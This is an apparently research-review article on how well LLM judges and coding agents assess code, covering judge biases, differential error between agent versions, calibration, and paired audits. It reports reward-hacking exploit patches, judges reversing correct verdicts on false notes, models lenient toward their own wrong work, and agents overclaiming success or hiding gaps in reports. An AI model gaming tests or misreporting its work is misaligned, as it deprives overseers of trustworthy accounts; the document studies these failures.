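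The software granted 51.2% of requests for an equivalent pass. Of the 62 it refused, 47 failed on the agent's code or broke an existing test, 6 passed on the old code, and the Reviewer rejected 9. In one of those 9, the command should accept a list of file paths, but the rewritten test checked only one path.

This procedure corrects false rejections caused by names and interfaces, but a loosely rewritten test can cause a false acceptance. The Reviewer approved one rewritten test of a time limit even though it noted that the test no longer checked some related settings.

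### How much does running the code add?

The clearest evidence comes from running code to check judges' predictions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model wrote new tests to stop known exploits, which are patches that pass a task's existing tests without solving the task. A judge then predicted whether each new test would accept the reference patch and reject the exploit. The researchers ran the tests that the judge had approved and got a clear result for 61 of them. Only 31 did both, while 14 rejected the reference patch and 16 let the exploit through.

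A judge with tools can still miss the relevant state. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of general computer use, compared an agentic judge with a program that inspects the state of each application. The program agreed with the human verdict on 113 of 120 trajectories, and the judge agreed on 95. The judge could request more screenshots, but these showed only part of a terminal window, so it had to guess the rest. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the program agreed with humans 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A task-level verdict combines several items, so even a low error rate per item can lead to many wrong verdicts.

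Access to the environment usually helps a judge. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which covers 516 trajectories in web search, data systems and graphical interfaces, a judge that could interact with the environment consistently did better than one that only read the record. You et al. found less consistent gains on benchmarks that mostly measure agreement with people's preferences, where there may be little for a judge to look up.

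LLM judges still have difficulty with long records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that they agreed well with people on whether an agent had read a forbidden file or damaged its environment, but struggled to tell whether it had followed its instructions throughout. Checking that requires keeping track of everything the agent did, whereas a judge can settle the other two questions by finding a single event.

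### Does the verdict rest on the evidence?

A judge can carry out many checks without finding evidence that separates right code from wrong. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, argue that when a judge compares two solutions, useful evidence must be independent of the solutions and must differ between them. In the date bug, the answer to "Does the patch change the exported dates?" is yes for both the correct patch and the one that adds a day, but the answer to "What date does the 20:00 invoice show?" is different for each.

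Aly and colleagues tested MARCH, a published system designed to check text against documents, on pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle bug. One copy of a model gives an opinion about a program, a second turns that opinion into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first copy's reasoning. MARCH then chooses the program with more confirmed claims. It chose the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, while the same model chose it in 73.4% when asked directly.

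MARCH did so badly because it declared most comparisons a tie. In 76.6% of the ties, it had asked the same questions about both programs. The checker also agreed with 80.7% of the claims, probably because it had only the problem and the program to check them against. When Aly and colleagues excluded the comparisons with identical questions, accuracy on the remaining half rose to 36.9%, still far below that of the direct judge. The models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the checker never ran the programs. But the result shows that splitting a judgment into steps can make it worse if no step adds new evidence. Evaluators can check a judge's logs for identical questions without knowing the right answers.

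A judge may find the decisive evidence and still not use it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four agentic judges the task, the trajectory and tools for examining the result. They then added a one-sentence note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict. False notes reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that were originally correct, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the work because the expert had supposedly failed it.

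A panel of three models, one of them also among the four judges under test, compared each reversed verdict with the judge's original one. In 67% to 75% of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated as before and reached the correct conclusion, then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped early or invented evidence. Reversals seemed rarer where the judge could run tests, as on SWE-bench Verified, though Brown and colleagues didn't measure this directly. Asking for more investigation may not help, since the Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often in longer investigations, perhaps because difficult cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

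The best remedy tested was an instruction to distrust any earlier verdict. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the model also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%, even though the note was right in those cases.

This matters for UserSWE, whose Reviewer reads the Judge's verdict before giving its own. The high rate of rewrites shows that the Reviewer doesn't simply defer, and Brown and colleagues found that a claim from an earlier LLM judge had less influence than one from an expert, though the effect was still substantial. The Reviewer would be less exposed to this influence if it recorded its own verdict from the test results before reading the Judge's.

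## How wrong are LLM judges, and does the error cancel when two agents are compared?

A judge that makes mistakes can still compare two agents fairly, but only if its error rates don't depend on which agent wrote the code. Teams assume this condition holds when they test a new version of an agent against the old one. They keep the judge and its prompt fixed, score both versions, and trust the difference more than either score.

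### How accurate are judges on code?

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) asks a judge to pick the correct one of two answers to a programming problem. The benchmark has 5,352 such pairs, which cover writing programs, repairing them and writing tests. All the judges it compared across benchmarks were substantially less accurate on its program-writing pairs than on earlier benchmarks.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested two small open models and a GPT model of unspecified version as judges on the same pairs. GPT chose the correct answer in 80.0% of the program-writing pairs, 82.9% of the repair pairs and 77.5% of the test-writing pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On program writing, it was right on 97% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. Some of that gap is expected, because CodeJudgeBench labels a pair as hard when strong judges tend to get it wrong.

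The researchers then added a one-line note about the answer shown first and left the code unchanged. One note described that answer's tone as confident and constructive. The table gives accuracy on the program-writing pairs.

| Judge | Correct answer first, no note | Correct answer second, no note | Note on the correct answer | Note on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.5% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
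| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 61.0% | 44.3% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT | 80.0% | not tested | 88.9% | not tested |

Changing only the order of the answers moved Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy by 17 points, and the note had a much larger effect. GPT's rise to 88.9% may not mean that it judged better, because Zhao and colleagues report its results only with the correct answer first, and a judge that simply favoured the answer with the note would show the same rise. Other notes lowered GPT's accuracy. With a note that mentioned "rich formatting and engaging trivia", its accuracy on test writing fell from 77.5% to 61.0%.

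Measuring a judge's consistency is a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy. GPT made the same choice 85% of the time when given the same program-writing pair twice, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so 59% of the time. The note about tone raised Qwen's consistency to 86%, because it followed the note both times.

LLM judges can also fail to return a usable verdict. Qwen3-4B gave one for only 44% of all pairs. It often kept writing until it ran out of space, or started solving the problem itself. Its accuracy figures exclude the pairs without a usable verdict, so a team that counted those as failures would get very different results.

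Zhao and colleagues recommend showing every pair in both orders, but this doesn't help when a judge scores a single patch. The problems in CodeJudgeBench also come from programming contests, whereas the patches in coding benchmarks change large repositories.

### Single events and whole trajectories

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* tested judges on longer records. Three annotators labelled 200 trajectories, and their majority label served as the reference. Each cell in the table shows how often a judge agreed with that label, followed by Cohen's kappa.

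| Question for the judge | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files and no others? | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Did it alter its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |
| Did it follow its instructions? | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |

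The percentages suggest that the two better judges handle single events well and have trouble with instructions, but kappa supports only part of this. Unnecessary changes to the environment were so rare that a judge that never reported one would have agreed with the annotators about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers rightly point out that kappa is unreliable when one label dominates, but 98% agreement here is still no evidence that a judge can find the rare violation. The only clear success is Gemini-3-Flash on file reading.

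The same model had the best result on instructions, at 72%. Most of the disagreements were in runs with exceptionally long logs, so a judge may do worse on the long tasks that agents now attempt.

### What happens to the difference between two agents

The formula for SWE-Bench Pro's grading errors also applies to judges. Let p be an agent's true success rate, TPR (the *true positive rate*) the share of correct patches that the judge accepts, and FPR (the *false positive rate*) its rate of false acceptance. The judged success rate q is then

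$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p) = \text{FPR} + J\,p, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

J, or Youden's index, measures how well the judge separates correct patches from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both at the same rate. If the judge's error rates are the same for an old and a new agent, the FPR cancels and the judged difference is J times the true difference. As long as J is positive, an imperfect judge makes the improvement look smaller but never reverses it.

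If the error rates differ, a second term appears:

$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = J_{\text{old}}\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) + \delta,$$

$$\delta = (\text{TPR}_{\text{new}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{old}})\,p_{\text{new}} + (\text{FPR}_{\text{new}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{old}})(1 - p_{\text{new}}).$$

The term δ is the effect of *differential judge error*, meaning error whose rate depends on the agent. It can be positive or negative, and it doesn't shrink when the two agents are close in ability.

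Suppose the old agent solves 50% of tasks and the new one 54%. The judge accepts 90% of correct patches from both and 40% of the old agent's wrong patches, so the old agent's judged rate is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 65%. The new agent's judged rate depends on how many of its wrong patches the judge accepts:

| FPR for the new agent | Its judged rate | Judged difference | Difference after correction with the old agent's error rates |
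|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 67.0% | +2.0 points | +4.0 points |
| 0.52 | 72.5% | +7.5 points | +15.0 points |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | −2.6 points | −5.2 points |

The true difference is 4 points in every row. The measured difference is half that when the judge is equally lenient with both agents, and nearly double when it is more lenient with the new agent. When the judge is stricter with the new agent, that agent looks worse than the old one even though it is better. In this example, the measured improvement disappears once the judge accepts the new agent's wrong patches only about 4 points less often than the old agent's.

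The last column applies a standard correction from epidemiology, where doctors use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A team measures the judge's error rates on the old agent's labelled patches, then solves the equation for the new agent's success rate:

$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{q_{\text{new}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{old}}}{J_{\text{old}}}.$$

This correction recovers the true difference if the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. Otherwise, an error of δ divided by J remains. Here J is 0.5, so the correction doubles δ from 5.5 points to 11, whereas the uncorrected difference was off by 3.5 points.

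### How much error rates vary between coding agents

Li (2026) measured these quantities in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* on 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The submissions all used mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings, and solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the 250 sampled tasks. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, received the project's name, the issue and the patch, but could not run anything. The benchmark's tests supplied the reference verdicts.

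| Judge | Wrong patches accepted, median agent | Range across the 35 agents | Correct patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

These judges accept most correct patches but also a large share of the wrong ones, and that share varies greatly from agent to agent. Some of the variation could come from the tasks. If one agent fails only on tasks where wrong patches are hard to spot, even a judge that treats all agents alike will accept more of that agent's failures. Li therefore compared each agent's failures with other agents' failures on the same tasks.

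The judges still accepted a larger share of wrong patches from better agents. On the same tasks, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. For each judge, the rank correlation between agents' false acceptance rates and their success rates was between 0.76 and 0.87. The correlation fell to about zero when Li shuffled the verdicts among agents within each task and test result, so it doesn't come from differences in which tasks the agents fail. The judges also accepted a larger share of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller.

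Li later repeated the analysis with eight submissions that used another harness, OpenHands. False acceptance was 18 to 28 points higher for the top four than for the bottom four. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to mini-SWE-agent, though the judges and the 250 tasks were the same.

Li found a similar pattern in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels, after reanalysing the released verdicts of 15 automatic evaluators on four agents. All 15 marked failed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, as successes more often than the other agents' failed attempts on the same tasks. All 15 made this error less often for Llama 3.3, the least successful agent. The differences were smaller, averaging 5 points for Claude and 7 for Llama, and four agents are too few to establish a trend.

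### Would the judges have changed a release decision?

Before seeing any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, mostly model upgrades such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. For each pair, Li used the test results to decide whether the new version was better, worse, or impossible to call from the data, and made the same decision separately from each judge's verdicts. With three judges, that makes 60 comparisons between a judge's decision and the tests'.

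The judges' decisions differed from the tests' in 11 of the 60 comparisons. The tests detected an improvement in 27 comparisons, and the judges missed three of these. The tests were inconclusive in the other 33, but the judges reported an improvement in eight of them. No judge preferred a version that the tests showed to be significantly worse.

The judges disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 comparisons (18%). That is better than in simulations, where a judge of similar accuracy whose errors did not depend on the agent disagreed about 33% of the time. Such a judge only shrinks the differences between agents, so it misses many real improvements. The actual judges were more lenient with stronger agents, which partly restored the differences that their other errors had shrunk. As a result, their mistakes were mostly unjustified confidence that the new version was better. Some of those upgrades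 may be real, since the tests also favoured the new version in six of the eight cases, though not by enough to be sure.

One of the eight concerns two submissions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer of which used more reasoning effort and a later version of mini-SWE-agent. Measured by the tests, the success rate changed by −0.4 points from the older submission to the newer one, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +4.4. Measured by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, it improved by 9.6 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 16.0.

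Across the 60 comparisons, the judged difference was off by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 at worst. An average error of 3.8 points matters little when the agents are far apart, and each judge's ranking of all 35 agents agreed well with the tests' ranking (Kendall's tau between 0.71 and 0.79). But half of the successive versions differed by less than five points, so the judge's error was often about as large as the difference a team would want to measure.

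Combining the judges helped only a little. The average error was 4.3 points when they took a majority vote and 3.0 points when their stated probabilities were averaged. All three judges were more lenient with stronger agents, so their errors did not cancel.

### Why old labels make it worse

Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. It made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases, and in 35% of cases it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%.

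The judges' typical values of J were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any difference in error rates by roughly three to five. It also multiplied ordinary sampling noise. In simulations with no agent-specific error, the correction made the average error 1.5 to 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times in the real data. Noise therefore explains part of the increase, but most of it comes from error rates that changed between versions.

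The correction does less harm when the judge is better. Claude Opus 5.5, which Li had planned to use as a fourth judge, stopped responding after 87% of the patches. On that incomplete set, the correction raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. On AgentRewardBench, the increase was from 4.3 to 6.7 points. An increase by a factor of five is clearly not typical of all judges.

### A judge with a stricter standard

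The study's one confident reversal of two agents' ranking was on customer-service tasks. Li had four judges assess τ-bench conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than Claude on the retail tasks according to τ-bench's own check of the final database, but 17.8 points better according to GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges.

τ-bench's written policy forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, on average 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. The database check ignores the rule, but Li's prompt asked the judges whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

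Those rejections were arguably right under the policy. The judge and the database check measured different things, and a difference in the agents' habits became a difference in their scores. The same could happen in coding if the judge's prompt asks for "good engineering practice", the tests check only behaviour, and one agent writes longer comments. A team has to decide which standard it cares about before it can say that the judge is wrong.

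Claude scored higher with the other three judges, as it did on the database check, but they exaggerated its lead. Combining the judges worked well here because GPT-6 Sol's errors ran in the opposite direction from the others'. When a conversation passed only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the error in the retail comparison fell to 0.5 points.

### Looking for the cause

One plausible explanation is that a strong agent's wrong patches look more like correct ones, but Li's data don't establish this, and two more specific versions of it failed.

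If near misses mislead judges, judges should accept more failures on tasks that other agents solved, because a failed attempt at those tasks is more likely to have come close. They did so on AgentRewardBench, but on SWE-bench Verified they accepted fewer wrong patches on tasks that many other agents had solved.

Strong agents might also describe their work more persuasively. Li tested whether agents' messages sway judges, using 21 agents and 100 tasks. Each judge saw every patch three times: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written for another task. Adding the agent's own message changed the three judges' acceptance of wrong patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, none distinguishable from zero. The upper ends of the intervals range from about 1 to 3.5 points. These messages can't explain the agent-dependent errors in the main experiment, because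 the judges there saw only patches.

This result is reassuring for benchmarks that show the judge a short closing message, but it doesn't extend to judges that read the whole trajectory. It is also consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding about notes from a supposed expert, because those notes were presented as coming from an outside authority and an agent's summary of its own work is not.

Another suspect is a judge's preference for its own model family, the reason UserSWE pairs judges from two companies. The evidence for it here is weak:

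- On AgentRewardBench, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and a Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. A Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. These were the only three of 14 such comparisons that stood out from chance.
- On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini, from the same company, favoured Claude.
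- Zhao and colleagues labelled the correct answer as the work of the judge's own family. GPT's accuracy should have risen if it favoured its family, but it stayed level on program writing and fell by 3 points on test writing.

The last test used a label rather than the family's actual writing style, so it could miss a preference for that style. Even so, using a judge from another company doesn't remove differential error. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same leniency towards strong agents as the two OpenAI judges.

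### Could the tests be at fault?

Many of the patches that judges accepted but tests marked wrong may have been correct, since some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject valid work. If strong agents fail these unfair tests more often than weak agents do, judges could seem lenient towards strong agents when they are correctly accepting valid patches.

To check, Li gave a separate model, GPT-5.5, 489 patches along with the developers' reference patch and the changes to the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

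| Test result and judges' verdict | Patches | Share where GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, but most judges accepted | 175 | 23.4% |
| Passed, but most judges rejected | 175 | 49.1% |
| Failed, and all judges rejected | 69 | 2.9% |
| Passed, and all judges accepted | 70 | 2.9% |

When the judges and the tests disagreed, GPT-5.5 often classified the tests as wrong. About half of the patches that passed the tests but that most judges rejected may be wrong, which fits the evidence that the benchmark's tests let incomplete fixes through. The judges are therefore somewhat more accurate than their raw error rates suggest.

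The check did not support the idea that unfair tests explain the pattern. GPT-5.5 disagreed with test failures at about the same rate for strong and weak agents. Adjusting for its judgments lowered the average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 points and left their correlation with agent ability almost unchanged.

However, GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the judges. If all of these models mistake a strong agent's wrong patches for correct ones, the check would miss those errors. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither has labelled any yet.

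The study has other limitations. Its single author keeps the code, the study plan and the individual verdicts private, so other researchers can't yet check the analysis. GPT-6 Sol helped with the design, the code and the writing, and was also one of the judges. The judges saw only patches, so their error rates are weak evidence about a judge like SWE-Together's, which inspects the repository and the test results. That judge may well be more accurate, but its overall agreement with people doesn't show whether it is equally accurate for every agent.

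### Auditing both versions

Li recommends a *paired audit* for comparing two versions. The team draws tasks at random, establishes whether each version really solved each one, and calculates the difference. Because both versions attempt the same tasks and the labels come from their current outputs, the judge's errors on older versions don't affect the comparison. Some teams check the judge by rescoring a fixed set of old, labelled outputs at every release. This shows whether the judge has changed, but not how it scores the new version's patches.

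The judge can still contribute, because it can cheaply score the tasks that nobody has labelled. The estimate of the true difference is

$$\hat D = \lambda\,Z_{\text{all}} + \left(H_{\text{audit}} - \lambda\,Z_{\text{audit}}\right).$$

Here $Z_{\text{all}}$ is the judged difference on all tasks, and $Z_{\text{audit}}$ and $H_{\text{audit}}$ are the judged and true differences on the audited tasks. λ sets how much the judge's scores count. Suppose the judged difference is 7.5 points on all 500 tasks. On 100 audited tasks, the judged difference is 9 points and the true one is 5. With λ = 1, the estimate is 7.5 + 5 − 9 = 3.5 points. With λ = 0.2, it is 1.5 + 5 − 1.8 = 4.7 points, and with λ = 0, which ignores the judge, it is 5. Any systematic bias enters the formula twice with opposite signs and cancels on average, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

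On the SWE-bench version pairs, the judge saved very little labelling:

| Method, with 80 audited tasks | Average width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.9 points |
| Labels and judge, λ = 1 | 19.8 points |
| Labels and judge, λ chosen from the data | 14.2 points |

With a well-chosen weight on the judge's verdicts, the interval was about 5% narrower than with labels alone. Giving the judge full weight was worse than not using it. On AgentRewardBench, the best method narrowed the interval by 13%. Concentrating the audit on tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed didn't help on SWE-bench either, where the interval averaged 15.0 points wide.

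The saving is small because successive versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only tasks that exactly one of the two versions solves help determine which is better, and the judges were less accurate on those tasks. Across all tasks, the judged difference between versions correlated with the true difference at only about 0.2.

When a project has trustworthy tests, a team can run them on every task and doesn't need a judge to compare correctness. An audit is more useful for work that tests don't cover, where each label takes an expert's time. Li suggests auditing at least roughly 40 tasks, because intervals from smaller audits can be too narrow. Li would use the judge to decide which comparisons to audit.

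A close comparison needs many more labels than that. Suppose two versions differ by 5 points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a fixed set of 500 tasks, a team would need to label about 305 of them, or 276 with a judge as informative as those on AgentRewardBench. To show that the new version will do better on future tasks, the team would need about 778 labelled tasks without the judge or 613 with it, both more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

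## Can a coding agent judge its own work?

Auditing patches by hand is slow, so it would help if agents could tell which of their own patches are wrong. An agent can predict whether it will succeed, check the result before submitting it, and report afterwards what it did. On the date bug, it might put its chance of success at 80%, run a test on the 09:00 invoice, and write that the export now works. Each of these needs its own measure, because an agent can fail to fix the bug and truthfully say so, or submit a correct patch and claim a check it never ran.

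### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's predictions are *calibrated* if they come true as often as they imply. Of all the tasks to which the agent gives a 70% chance, it should solve 70%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p,$$

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for correct work and 0 for incorrect work. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated agent has an ECE of 0.

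*Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher estimates than failures. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose an agent solves three of ten tasks. Its estimates could do well on either measure and badly on the other:

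| The agent's estimates | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every task | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the three successes, 80% for the seven failures | 0.59 | 1 |

The constant estimate is right on average but doesn't help a developer choose which patches to inspect. The other estimates separate every failure from the successes, but a developer who takes "80%" literally will accept the failures too. Poor calibration is easier to fix, because past results show how often patches rated "80%" actually succeeded. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) points out that rescaling the estimates without changing their order lowers the ECE and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

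### Predicting success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote a patch for each task, and other copies estimated its chance of success at different stages. The estimators could read the repository but not change it, so their judgments relied more on reading code than on testing it.

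| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate on reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate when told to find bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC on reviewing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when told to find bugs first | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

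Every average estimate was far too high, and the reviewers could barely rank good patches above bad ones. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after seeing the patch, perhaps because a plausible patch reassures a reviewer. This difference could be due to chance, since each model had only 22 to 35 successes and the 95% intervals are wide. The interval for the AUROC of 0.58, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

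Asking the models to look for bugs in a patch, rather than confirm that it works, improved calibration for all three. In one task, an unsuccessful patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output, and gave it 25%.

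For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, asking for bugs lowered the estimates by almost the same amount on passing patches (11 points) as on failing ones (12 points). Its ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30 only because the original estimates were too high. Rescaling those estimates, which cannot improve the ranking of the patches, brought the ECE down to 0.01 without any search for bugs. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failing patches than on passing ones, which suggests they found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

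A drop in confidence during the work was no better at predicting failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters. It fell about as much on tasks the agent solved as on those it failed, so stopping a run when confidence drops would also end runs that would have succeeded. In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), several models grew more overconfident as they worked.

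OpenAI later judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks broken, so some patches counted as failures may have been correct. Such errors probably weakened the measured discrimination but explain little of the overconfidence. If Datacurve's estimates of the benchmark's error rates are right, the true success rates would be about 39%, 20% and 27%.

The models are also no longer current, and there are signs that better models are less overconfident. The 2025 study found that overconfidence fell with each newer Claude model it tested. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before they worked on terminal tasks. All of them were overconfident, by amounts ranging from 13 points for GLM-5.2 on the easier benchmark to 41 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one.

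### Checking the work before submission

Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, an agent can run the code as it works. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examines how much this helps. In its 20-request sequences, agents submitted each piece of work when they judged it complete. Hidden tests then checked the work, but the agents did not see the results. BOBA calls a submission that fails the new request's tests a *silent miss*.

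Agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. When a test run had passed, 8.3% of submissions were silent misses, compared with 8.6% of submissions overall. The study also took a closer look at 300 silent misses and 300 accepted submissions from five models, in earlier runs that ended at the first failure:

| What the agent did | Silent misses | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
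| Ended on a passing test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Ended on a passing test run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

A passing run followed by a claim of success was more common before a failure than before a success. The gap was widest for Claude Fable 5, but no model showed the reverse. The value of a passing test as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs with right patches than with wrong ones:

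$$\text{odds after the pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a developer thinks a patch has a 70% chance of being right. If 95% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones pass a test, a pass raises that chance to 92%. With the table's rates of 73% and 78%, a pass lowers the chance from 70% to 69%, and that drop could be noise.

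Agents usually keep editing until their tests pass. Running the tests may well improve the code, but the last test result will then be a pass whether or not the patch is right.

The other reason is that an agent often writes its code and its tests from the same reading of the request. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls the result a common-mode failure, an engineering term for two safeguards that fail together from the same cause. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that every exported date is one day early. It adds a day to each date, then writes a test with the 09:00 invoice, and the test passes. Because of the same belief, the agent has no reason to try an evening invoice, so it doesn't discover that its patch is wrong.

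In one BOBA sequence, an agent added three markers to a command-line library, two of which could each register a command on their own. The next request, made in a fresh conversation, was for markers that programmers could combine on one function. The agent decided that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote them. It checked the combined form, saw all 41 application tests pass and submitted. But the markers no longer registered a command when used alone, and two hidden tests from the earlier request failed.

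Tests that the agent did not write are somewhat better evidence. In 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined which tests the agent was running when it first got a pass. If those tests included the module or file that holds the hidden tests, the patch was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for other tests from the repository.

A failing test is more informative in principle, but agents may dismiss it. In at least 43 of BOBA's 300 silent misses, the agent's output mentioned a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention still reported a failure. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents develop features in stages, agents usually dismissed a failed test at the end of a stage. In one set of 321 cases, agents had first run the same test on the starting code, to see whether it already failed there, only 23 times. On stages where some runs ended with a pass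 and others with a failure, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time after a pass and 47.9% after a failure.

Repeating the whole task is no substitute for a better test, because an agent may return a wrong patch in every run (*Confident and Wrong*, 2026).

A fresh copy of the model, or a different model, could review the patch instead. BOBA had ten models each judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The models could write and run tests. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it rejected only 23% of the wrong implementations and accepted 92% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong ones and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdicts did almost nothing to distinguish them. The wrong implementations were hard to catch because an agent had already submitted each one as finished.

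The three OpenAI models were also more lenient with their own work. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models. They rejected fewer of their own correct implementations too, so their leniency raised the marks without making them better at telling correct work from wrong.

Some of BOBA's misses were probably good work. A judge model reran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These failures would affect the estimated miss rate more than the comparison between submissions with and without a passing test.

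### Reporting what was done

An agent's report can be accurate even if its patch is wrong. Studies of these reports compare them with the record of what the agent did, but they define a false claim in different ways.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say an agent overclaims only if its final message asserts an action, or a degree of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. The agent's intentions and the quality of its work don't matter. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to describe the scope of their review. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appears in no other file.

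Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. An LLM judge then sorted the reports on the incomplete reviews:

| Report on an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have covered everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count the reports in the top two rows as misleading, a total of 80.4%. About a third of those contain no false statement about coverage. Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage in 10% of its incomplete reviews and left out the gap in 66%, while Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59% and left out the gap in none. A benchmark that penalised only false statements would therefore rate Grok-4.6 as far more honest, even though its reports misled readers more often.

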